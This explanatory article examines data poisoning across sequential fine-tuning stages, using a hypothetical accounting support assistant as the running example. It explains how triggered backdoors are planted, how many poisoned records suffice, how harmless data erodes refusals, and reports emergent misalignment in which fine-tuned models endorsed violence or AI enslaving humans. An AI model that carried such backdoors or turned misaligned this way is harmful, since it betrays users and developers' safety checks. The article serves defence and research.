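# Data poisoning risks in sequential fine-tuning of pretrained language models

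## What sequential fine-tuning is and where an attacker can reach it

Fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned general language from a very large body of text. In sequential fine-tuning, a developer does this in several stages, each with its own dataset and objective. Each stage starts from the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) that the previous stage produced. In data poisoning, an attacker writes or alters some of the training records to change the finished model. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that the data often come from third parties and developers cannot always vouch for them, which gives attackers an opening at every stage.

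Training in stages is common practice. The Allen Institute for AI has documented its open models in unusual detail. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages after the base model is complete, each with its own dataset. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that Tülu 3, an earlier open recipe, used about a million instruction examples, about a million preference pairs, and some 10,000 prompts for a last round of reinforcement learning. Other language models wrote most of the instruction examples, and no team reads a million records one by one.

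### One pipeline from start to finish

Suppose a company that sells accounting software wants a support assistant. It downloads an open model from a developer it trusts and has good reason to think nobody has planted anything in it. This is the trusted base model. It may be a raw pretrained model, or the developer may have already trained it to refuse harmful requests. In the second case, the company's own fine-tuning stages may weaken that safety training.

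For its first stage the company takes a public instruction dataset of 50,000 prompts, each with the response a good assistant should give, and runs supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Lambert illustrates the effect with a question about the capital of France. A raw model may simply continue with more questions about capitals, while a model after SFT answers "Paris". Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

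$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here *N* is the number of examples, *x* is a prompt, *y* is the recorded response, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to that response. An example adds about 4.6 to the sum if the model gives its response a probability of 0.01, and about 0.7 if the probability is 0.5. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to reproduce the responses in the dataset. It has no term for whether a response is true, safe or honestly written, so training adjusts the weights to fit a poisoned example in the same way as a good one.

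The second stage uses preference pairs. A vendor's annotators mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the company trains on 20,000 of these judgements with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO widens the gap in probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the stage-one model. A setting controls how far the new model may move from that copy.

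The company could instead have used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which first trains a separate reward model to give preferred answers higher scores. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely while penalising drift from the stage-one model. A dishonest label affects the assistant directly under DPO, but under PPO it does so only through what the reward model learned from it. Both methods start from the stage-one model's weights and discourage drift from that model, so any behaviour planted in stage one is present when stage two begins, and moving away from it is penalised.

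In the third stage, the company turns its own customer logs into prompts and responses and runs SFT again with the same loss. To save memory, it uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the existing weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For each selected weight matrix, LoRA trains two thin matrices whose product is a correction to the large one. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has almost 17 million numbers, while a typical adapter for it has about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. The company can merge the adapter into the model or keep it as a separate file. Adapter files are easy to share, and sharing them publicly is now common. The model that customers will use after this stage has been shaped by three datasets, each written by a different group of people.

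### Data splits and checkpoints

Before each stage, the company divides its records into three parts. It trains the model on the training set, the only part that changes the weights. It uses the validation set to compare versions of the model and choose one. It doesn't use the test set until that choice is final, so that it can get a fair estimate of how well the chosen version works.

These versions are checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. With 16 examples per update, one pass through 50,000 examples takes 3,125 updates, so a company that saves a checkpoint every 500 updates has six, plus the final one. It usually keeps the one with the best validation score and starts the next stage from it. The Olmo 3 team ran each of its later stages several times with different learning rates and other settings, so it could also choose between runs.

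Validation records therefore influence the outcome without entering the training loss, and an attacker who can write them can try to steer the choice of checkpoint. A random split can put poisoned examples in the validation set without any extra effort from the attacker. If the public dataset contains 100 poisoned examples and the company randomly assigns 90 per cent of the data to training, five per cent to validation and five per cent to testing, about five poisoned examples will end up in the validation set and another five in the test set. A trusted validation set, which the company obtains and stores separately from the untrusted training data, avoids this.

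### What an attacker can write to

The attacker in the example never enters the company's network. How much they can do depends heavily on which files they can write to.

| What the attacker can write to | Where it enters the example | What it gives them | What they cannot touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | The public instruction dataset; in part, the customer logs | A direct pull on the weights, towards whatever response the record contains | The base weights, the training code and settings, the data of other stages |
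| Preference labels | The vendor's pairs | A say in which of two answers the stage favours | The prompts and answers themselves, if they control only the labels; the other stages |
| Validation records | The held-out part of an untrusted dataset | Influence over which checkpoint the company keeps | The weights inside any checkpoint; a trusted validation set |
| A shared adapter | A file the company downloads in place of training its own | A finished change to the model, made with data and an objective of their choosing | The frozen weights underneath; the company's later training and tests |

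*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) separates data poisoning, where the victim trains on bad data with its own procedure, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the training and hands over the result. A malicious adapter, unlike the other entry points, is model poisoning, so filtering the company's datasets does nothing against it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists two further kinds of access: direct editing of the model's weights, and use of a hosted fine-tuning service, to which the attacker uploads data without seeing the weights. The base model is trusted, which rules out weight editing before the pipeline starts. A hosted service raises a different problem, because the person who uploads the data is the attacker.

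A hostile customer can poison the customer logs only indirectly. Customers write one side of a conversation and the SFT loss trains the model on the other side, so the attacker has to get the wanted response out of the company's staff or an earlier version of the assistant. The preference vendor is more exposed. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors and that an adversary could become one, but they add that the practicality of this route has been studied less than that of poisoning web pages. In November 2026, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on somebody else's machine.

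One attacker may also reach several stages, for example by contributing to the public dataset and opening a customer account. Two attackers who don't know about each other can also each poison one source. Sanderson and colleagues study both cases. They leave out reinforcement learning where a fixed rule scores the answers, such as by checking a sum, because there are no preference labels for an outsider to corrupt. This reasoning holds when one trusted operator runs all of the training. They cite work showing that poisoning is possible when untrusted machines generate the answers.

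### A clean base model and a poisoned one

None of the four routes in the table reaches the weights of the trusted base model. Poisoning a base model before its owner receives it is a separate problem, which has been demonstrated in experiments. Li and colleagues describe one method that edits a backdoor into a model's weights with about 15 samples, and another that prepares a model so that the owner's fine-tuning activates the hidden behaviour.

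A company that trusts its starting model can subtract that model's weights from the fine-tuned weights to find exactly what fine-tuning changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) bases a detection method on this subtraction. After three stages of fine-tuning, the difference combines the changes from all three, and the company can separate them only if it kept the checkpoint from each stage. If the starting model was already poisoned, the subtraction removes the evidence because the poisoning is present in both sets of weights.

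Research on poisoned base models still helps answer a narrower question, whether planted behaviour survives later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoning 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data planted a backdoor that survived clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, although a second way of writing the poison left a much weaker one. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes a dormant backdoor that harmless later training strengthens. Its experiments planted the backdoor during SFT, with poison below one per cent of the data, but the argument depends only on the backdoor being present when reinforcement learning begins. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights, which carry no record of who tampered with them.

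### What the attacker wants

The best-known aim is to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears in the input. The trigger may be a word or a phrase, but Li and colleagues also list topics, cues in another language and patterns in the model's internal representation of text. In the example, the assistant would refuse to help with invoice fraud unless the request contained the right phrase.

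An attacker may instead want to weaken the model's safety in general, so that it becomes more willing to help anyone with harmful requests. Li and colleagues call this safety alignment drift, a term that also covers refusing harmless requests. The drift needs no trigger, and ordinary fine-tuning data can cause it even without an attacker.

An attacker's crudest aim is to lower the model's quality. A competitor might be satisfied with muddled answers about tax, for example. The first ordinary validation run is likely to reveal a general decline, so an attacker has reason to make it appear only with a trigger. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that poisoned models gave short, incoherent output on most inputs with the trigger phrase. Without the phrase, the poisoned model scored 47.4 and its clean counterpart 46.24, so the damaged model would have ranked slightly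 higher on an ordinary benchmark.

### How researchers measure the damage

Souly and colleagues use three measures that recur in this literature. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves properly. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs containing a phrase that resembles the trigger, and it indicates how specific the backdoor is to its exact trigger.

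Take 200 harmful requests that the support assistant ought to refuse. A tester puts each to the model three times: with the trigger, with a near-trigger, and plain. Invented results for three damaged models, one for each aim, might look like this:

| Model | Complies with trigger | Complies with near-trigger | Complies with plain request | ASR | Near-trigger accuracy | Clean accuracy | Score on accounting questions |
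|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 188 | 10 | 4 | 94% | 95% | 98% | 80, unchanged |
| General loss of safety | 150 | 148 | 150 | 75% | 26% | 25% | 80, unchanged |
| Lower quality | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1% | 99% | 98% | 61, down from 80 |

The model with an attack success rate (ASR) of 75 per cent complies just as often without the trigger, so its ASR is not evidence of a backdoor. The third model passes every safety measure, and only its score on the company's own task shows a problem. A tester should also run the triggered prompts through the model from before the suspect stage, because some phrases make even a clean model more compliant.

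Only someone who knows the trigger can calculate ASR. Researchers know it because they planted it, but the company does not. If the company tested the backdoored model in the first row, it would see a clean accuracy of 98 per cent and an unchanged task score.

Papers also use the same metric names for slightly different quantities. Khilar defines clean accuracy as the share of ordinary questions answered correctly, and reports about 0.88 for small models whose backdoors work nearly every time; the relevant figure is the change from the clean model. Sanderson and colleagues instead report a "clean ASR", the share of untriggered harmful requests with which the model complies. They judged responses by inspection, counting nonsense as a refusal and a bare promise to help as compliance. They also added scores from a clean reward model because ASR doesn't measure how much harmful detail an answer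 contains. Souly and colleagues used another language model to grade responses. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports ASR over 32 attempts at each prompt and counts a prompt as a success if any attempt succeeds, which yields higher figures than a single attempt would.

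## How later fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training

Later fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce a model's refusals, but the SFT loss scores only the new responses. If none of the company's 50,000 instruction records contains a harmful request, a model that would refuse to explain invoice fraud and a model that would explain it can have the same loss. The drift penalty in DPO and PPO helps only partly, because training computes it on that stage's prompts. Unless the trainer adds safety examples or a term that protects refusals, the refusals survive only if the updates happen not to change them. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model unsafe even if it was trustworthy when the company downloaded it.

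### Harmless data can reduce refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first demonstrated that later fine-tuning can weaken safety training, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used public instruction datasets. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 5. After training on Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst rating rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama-2. Training on Dolly weakened safety slightly less. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened it more.

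Openly harmful data did far more damage. Ten harmful examples took GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also greatly weaken safety in newer models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 randomly chosen Alpaca examples. Its ASR, here the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer, rose from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent. With LoRA, ASR was 2.4 per cent after training on the same 100 examples and 44.8 per cent after training on 5,000. Full training also cut the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 68.6 to 55.0, so it harmed the model's general performance as well as its safety.

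Li and colleagues tested attacks and harmless fine-tuning under the same protocol, on Llama models with one and three billion parameters and a Qwen model with four billion. One LoRA pass over 5,000 Alpaca examples did no measurable harm. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused more harmful requests afterwards, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct refused almost exactly as many as before. When 250 of the 5,000 examples were harmful question-and-answer pairs, both models complied with nearly every harmful request. Training on ten harmless pairs also removed most refusals if it continued until the model overfitted, or matched those few answers too closely.

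| Study | Model | Training data | Weights trained | Compliance with harmful requests, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | Set by OpenAI's service | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | All | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples | All | 6.2% → 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,000 Alpaca examples | LoRA | 6.2% → 44.8% |
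| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples | All | 7.3% → 63.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5,000 Alpaca examples | LoRA | 7.3% → 9.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5,000 Alpaca examples | LoRA | 18% → 5% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 5,000 Alpaca examples | LoRA | 0% → 1% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5,000 examples, 5% harmful | LoRA | 18% → 96% |
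| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 5,000 examples, 5% harmful | LoRA | 0% → 94% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 10 harmless pairs, overfitted | All | 26% → 94% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 10 harmless pairs, overfitted | All | 0% → 78% |

The two LoRA results for Llama on 5,000 Alpaca examples point in opposite directions. Guo and colleagues made five passes over the data, while Li and colleagues made one. The teams also used different versions of Llama, different harmful requests and different judges. Li and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as compliance, which could overstate the harm if an overfitted model answers with nonsense. The company in the example can't use any row of this table to predict how far its model's refusals will drop, so it has to measure them before and after its own training run.

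Poisoned data can also make a model refuse too often. When Li and colleagues poisoned ten per cent of an instruction dataset to cause this, the resulting models refused 24 to 27 per cent of ordinary requests, with no trigger involved.

Some older attacks did not carry over to the newer models. A weight-editing method that had worked almost perfectly on GPT-2 had a noticeable effect in only three of six tests, and its best success rate was 40 per cent. Earlier work had found that a backdoor planted in one language usually spread to others, with success rates generally above 90 per cent in BLOOM-7B and GPT-4o, but Li and colleagues saw no spread. Their result is limited evidence of progress because their models were small, and the earlier work had found more spread in larger ones. In Llama-3B, the English poison also worked only about one per cent of the time in English, so there was little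 effect that could spread to other languages.

### Why refusals are easy to lose

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a harmful reply *h* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here *h*₁ is the first token and *h*₍>₁₎ is the rest of the reply. Safety training can make the product very small by shrinking only the first factor. Suppose it cuts that factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, so the chance of the harmful reply falls from 45 per cent to 0.09 per cent. Later training that raises only the first factor back to 0.5 returns the chance to 45 per cent, even if the new data contain nothing harmful.

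Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's reply. They found that safety-trained models and their base versions differ much more in their predictions for the first few tokens of a harmful answer than for later ones. When they forced the Llama-2 base model, which had no safety training, to begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent. When they instead gave the safety-trained version the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued with harmful content 42.1 per cent of the time.

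Fine-tuning changes those same early tokens most. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, ASR rose from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent in six updates. Harmless data produced a similar but smaller rise. On a dialogue-summarising dataset, ASR reached 22.1 per cent after ten updates and only 25.5 per cent after more than 600. They suggest this happens because safety-trained chat models have learned to open ordinary replies with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the new data go straight to the answer. The mismatch causes very large updates at the start of the reply, which may also disturb the refusal openings.

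To test the account, they penalised changes to the first five tokens heavily and changes to later tokens lightly. After training on the harmful examples, ASR was 4.6 per cent instead of 88.9. The results for harmless data were less clear. On the summarising task, the penalty alone left ASR at 23.1 per cent, almost the same as with ordinary training. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, with no penalty, reduced it to 3.8 per cent. This supports the idea that oversized early updates weaken safety training, but it is weaker evidence on whether the first tokens are the ones to protect.

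*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO across the whole reply. The shallowness of safety training is therefore partly a result of how developers train. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal states separate harmful from harmless content more clearly as a reply goes on. These states can contain the information that a reply is harmful even while the model continues it.

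Guo and colleagues place the weakness in the last layers of the network, which turn internal signals into words. In their damaged models, the signal for refusing was still present, but the signal for complying had become stronger. Copying the safety-trained model's final-layer activations into the damaged model restored 96.9 per cent of the margin by which refusal words had outscored compliant ones. They present this as an alternative to the view that the damage comes from a few unusual training examples that conflict with safety, because even examples chosen to avoid such conflict pushed the attack success rate above 52 per cent. Their finding may still be compatible with the shallow account, because they measured at the first token of the reply, so the damage could be both late in the network and early in the answer. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other possible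 causes, including a pull back towards pretraining behaviour and similarity between the new data and the data used for safety training.

### Small amounts of poison and larger models

An attacker can cause a general loss of safety by adding openly harmful examples to an otherwise ordinary dataset. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, measured how few such examples are needed and whether larger models learn from them faster. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2%) were poisoned.

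They studied three threat models:

- **Malicious fine-tuning:** someone with access to a fine-tuning service hides answers to harmful requests among passages from books.
- **Imperfect curation:** nobody intends harm, but a company collects news articles that lean to one political side. The test data were hostile answers about Joe Biden.
- **Data contamination:** an outsider plants material that others will later collect. The test data taught a backdoor that made the model write vulnerable code when the prompt gave a certain year.

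Bowen and colleagues measured how much each model's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, had risen since before training. Larger models generally learned more of the bad behaviour. After five passes, the score of a model with ten times as many parameters rose about 0.15 more in the harmful-answer test and about 0.09 more in the political-bias test. Both trends were statistically significant. Larger models also tended to learn more in the backdoor test, but after five passes that trend was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.129). In the Gemma-2 series, the larger versions probably learned less. The team could not tell whether the large Gemma-2 models were unusually robust or the smallest one unusually weak.

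Li and colleagues found no consistent trend with model size in their poisoning tests, but their models ranged only from one to four billion parameters. Bowen and colleagues covered a much wider range and compared models within the same series, so their result is stronger evidence, although it comes from LoRA training on models released by 2024. A company choosing between two sizes of one model shouldn't assume that the larger one will retain its safety training better.

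The team also tried OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose moderation system blocked some of the harmful models but not others. Modified harmful data also got past it. Passing moderation is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is safe.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also cause problems that have little to do with refusals. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow bad behaviour starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, first published in February 2025. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws but did not mention them. The model then sometimes answered ordinary questions by recommending violence or saying that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions,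 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, as well as their content. They also found that the insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests stopped refusing but did not become broadly misaligned. A refusal test alone could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

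Betley and colleagues cite follow-up studies from 2025 that found the effect at rates of up to 40 per cent after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. In another study they cite, the effect appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the examples were insecure code. If that holds more widely, a hundred bad records in the company's public dataset of 50,000 are unlikely to cause the effect. The customer logs are a more likely source, because one bad habit among support staff, such as giving careless tax advice, could appear in most of them without any attacker.

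Fine-tuning data can pass on bad behaviour without visibly containing it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but another model trained on the rest could still become misaligned.

Two studies from 2026 make the effect look less uniform. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets and tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. They expressed each rise as a share of the room left for it to rise:

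$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

A behaviour that goes from 20 to 60 per cent of replies scores 0.5. The average score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear link to model size. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since the model also did worse on capability tests. Qwen's score may be low because LoRA reaches fewer of the relevant weights in its architecture. Average refusal rates moved by at most 6.3 percentage points in any model, which fits the distinction Betley and colleagues draw. Averaged over these models, the insecure-code dataset scored 0.00 on the original eight questions, although it did make their answers more discriminatory.

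Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the effect. When Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for response length, most of that rapid recovery disappeared, so a little good data may not repair a model quickly.

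### Telling an attack from ordinary safety loss

Suppose the company tests its assistant after the first stage and finds that it now answers a third of the harmful requests it used to refuse. That result does not show whether somebody caused the drop in refusals on purpose.

Reading the training data may not show whether it will weaken a model's safety training either. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) showed that harmless records can cause the same change from refusing to complying as harmful ones. An attacker could prepare such records deliberately, but they could also occur by accident. For example, a customer might ask how duplicate-invoice fraud works in order to spot it, and a staff member might sensibly answer a question the model would have refused.

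A more useful test is a control run, in which the company starts from the same checkpoint, keeps every setting the same, and trains on a similar amount of data from a source it trusts. If refusals fall just as far, the training recipe is enough to explain the drop. Domingues and colleagues used a stricter version, with the same prompts but good answers, and their control models showed almost no emergent misalignment. If only the suspect data cause the drop, the company can repeat the run, leaving out one source at a time. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* proposes scoring individual examples by how much they degrade safety, which could narrow the search further. A damaging record does not prove bad intent, so the company also needs to know who supplied it and whether the other damaging records came from the same place.

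What the company should do next depends on whether the model lost its refusals through ordinary fine-tuning or through an attack. If the loss is ordinary, a filter for malicious records will find nothing, and the remedy is gentler training or added safety examples. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring the attack success rate (ASR) back to zero after training on 100 harmless ones. If the loss came from an attack, the same ten examples might restore refusals to plain requests but leave a backdoor in place. The company would then do better to drop the data source, return to the checkpoint from before that fine-tuning stage, and check everything else the same supplier provided.

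## How poisoned examples install a backdoor, and how many it takes

Ordinary SFT can install a backdoor in a model if the training data pairs harmful requests that contain the trigger with compliant answers, and harmful requests that lack it with refusals.

### How training ties a behaviour to a trigger

A toy model with two weights is enough to follow the process. One weight, *h*, covers whatever harmful requests have in common, and the other, *t*, covers the trigger. The model complies with a harmful request with probability

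$$P(\text{comply}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(h + t v)}}$$

where *v* is 1 if the request contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose safety training has left *h* at −4, and *t* is still 0. The model then complies with 1.8 per cent of harmful requests, with or without the trigger.

Each training step moves the weights in proportion to the gap between the recorded answer (1 for complying, 0 for refusing) and the model's current probability. It moves only the weights whose features appear in the example. A poisoned example contains both features and the gap is large at first, so the step raises *h* and *t* equally. A harmful request without the trigger contains only the first feature, so its refusal lowers *h* and leaves *t* alone. Alternating the two kinds of example, with a step size of 0.5, gives these results:

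| Pairs of examples seen | Complies with trigger | Complies without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 51% | 11% |
| 10 | 79% | 16% |
| 100 | 96% | 5% |

After ten pairs the model is less safe in general, because the poisoned examples have raised *h* as well as *t*. The refusals then bring *h* back down while *t* keeps rising. Without refusals in the data, the model would comply with about 40 per cent of plain harmful requests by the time it complied with 96 per cent of triggered ones, and an ordinary safety test would detect the problem.

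A question about sales tax contains neither feature, so training on it changes neither weight, and changing those weights doesn't affect its answer. But in a real language model, features share billions of weights, so training on poisoned examples also alters the answers to other inputs. The clean records limit this effect, because any drift in the model's ordinary answers raises the loss on those records, and later training steps correct it.

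Souly and colleagues examined one poisoned Llama model closely. It complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger, and refused all of those without a trigger and 93 per cent of those with a similar but incorrect one. Its score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 95 to 75 per cent. The same model fine-tuned without poison fell to 50 per cent, so the drop came from the fine-tuning data in general and was not a sign of poisoning.

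### Count matters more than share

Researchers used to describe the strength of a poisoning attack by its poison rate, the fraction of training examples that are poisoned. If success depended on this rate, larger datasets would be harder to poison because the attacker would need proportionally more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues tested this by varying the number of poisoned examples and the amount of clean data separately.

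Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of harmless instructions, triggered harmful questions with harmful answers, and plain harmful questions with refusals. The mixture always contained as many refusals as harmful answers. They shuffled the records, made one pass through them in batches of 32, and repeated each setting five times. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate (ASR), which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

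They summarised these runs with a fitted equation, in which *b* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* the size of the dataset:

$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86 \times n^{-0.86^{\,b}}$$

Solving the equation for an ASR of 80 per cent gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The required poison rate therefore falls from 3 per cent to 0.034 per cent. For the accounting company's public dataset of 50,000 records, the equation gives about 33, which is a rough guide at best. The team warns that other equations could fit the same runs, and this one can't produce an ASR above 86 per cent, although the model described above reached 96 per cent. The count also leaves out an equal number of matching refusals.

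The team repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The harmful-request backdoor needed more poisoned examples than it had in Llama. OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains models, so the team couldn't tell whether the cause was the training method, the learning rate or model size. They also planted a harmless backdoor that made the model answer in German. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, this backdoor's ASR passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The evidence for the largest dataset is weaker, because the team ran most of its settings only once to limit cost.

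The toy model suggests why the number of poisoned examples matters so much. In one pass over the data, the model trains once on each poisoned example, whatever the size of the clean dataset. A hundred times more clean data means about a hundred times more steps, but almost none of those extra steps involve the trigger, so they do little to weaken the rule.

### Data order and learning rate

This reasoning also implies that the size of each step should matter, and it does. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples at different learning rates. Pushing the ASR of the German backdoor above 80 per cent took 20 poisoned examples at the highest rate and 90 at the lowest, which was a sixteenth as large. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates. The number needed under one training recipe therefore doesn't carry over to another, even for the same model and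 backdoor.

The order of the data matters too. Poison worked best when the team spread it evenly through the dataset, as ordinary shuffling does. When they put all of it at the start, the clean examples that followed gradually weakened the backdoor, and after 100,000 of them the ASR was close to zero. Whether a backdoor survives a whole later stage is a separate question. Poison at the end worked well if there were at least 100 poisoned examples and the learning rate stayed constant. If the learning rate fell steadily towards zero, as it does in many training recipes, the last examples had little effect.

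Twenty poisoned examples could plant a backdoor at the start of training but not at the end, even though the model had no time to forget the ones at the end. Training on many harmless examples first seems to make the backdoor harder to learn, and the effect was smaller with fewer harmless examples. The result surprised the researchers, who have no good explanation for it.

### The pretraining result

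The same study's best-known finding concerns pretraining, which lies outside a pipeline that starts from a trusted base model. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install the backdoor but 100 were not, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

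Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* gives some reason for that caution. Its backdoor made a model take harmful actions while using software tools, which is more complicated than producing gibberish. At poison rates of 0.01 per cent and below, the trigger worked on at most 1.4 per cent of prompts by the end of training, though the researchers ran each of these settings only once.

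### Harder behaviours may need more poison

Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the attacker's goal. *SilentCall* (2026) studied a backdoor that makes an agent (a model that acts by using software tools) issue a hidden tool call. Each of its 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B combined 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples with 795 to 3,181 harmless ones. A run counted as a success if the attack success rate (ASR) was at least 90 per cent.

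No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. It showed no steady trend with the poison rate, so the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. These attacks needed more than ten times as many poisoned examples as those of Souly and colleagues. The extra complexity of a tool call may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different models, training settings and definitions of success.

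In *SilentCall*, whether a backdoor formed near the threshold depended on the random seed, which sets things such as the order of the data. The training loss didn't predict which runs would produce one. A company that trains once on a suspect dataset and finds no backdoor therefore can't assume that a second run on the same data will be safe. The harmless examples limited the behaviour to inputs with the trigger, as refusals do in the toy model. When poisoned examples outnumbered them, the behaviour appeared without the trigger too.

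### Poison without harmful answers

The poisoned records in these experiments contain the behaviour that the attacker wants, but Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found in *The 'Sure' Trap* that this isn't necessary. They paired harmful requests containing the trigger with only the word "Sure". As in the Llama experiments, they added an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, each paired with a refusal, and mixed both sets into a harmless instruction dataset.

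In one study, researchers trained Llama models with one and eight billion parameters on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 records. With 20 to 50 poisoned examples, the models began to open nearly every reply to a triggered harmful request with "Sure". With more than about 50, they followed this with a harmful answer 60 to 80 per cent of the time, though no training record contained one. Without the trigger, the one-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers less than 15 per cent of the time. Neither dataset size nor model size made much difference.

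This is likely because safety training acts mostly on the first few words of a reply, a weakness that Qi, Panda and colleagues described. If the poison gets the model to start with a compliant word, the model can continue as it would have before safety training.

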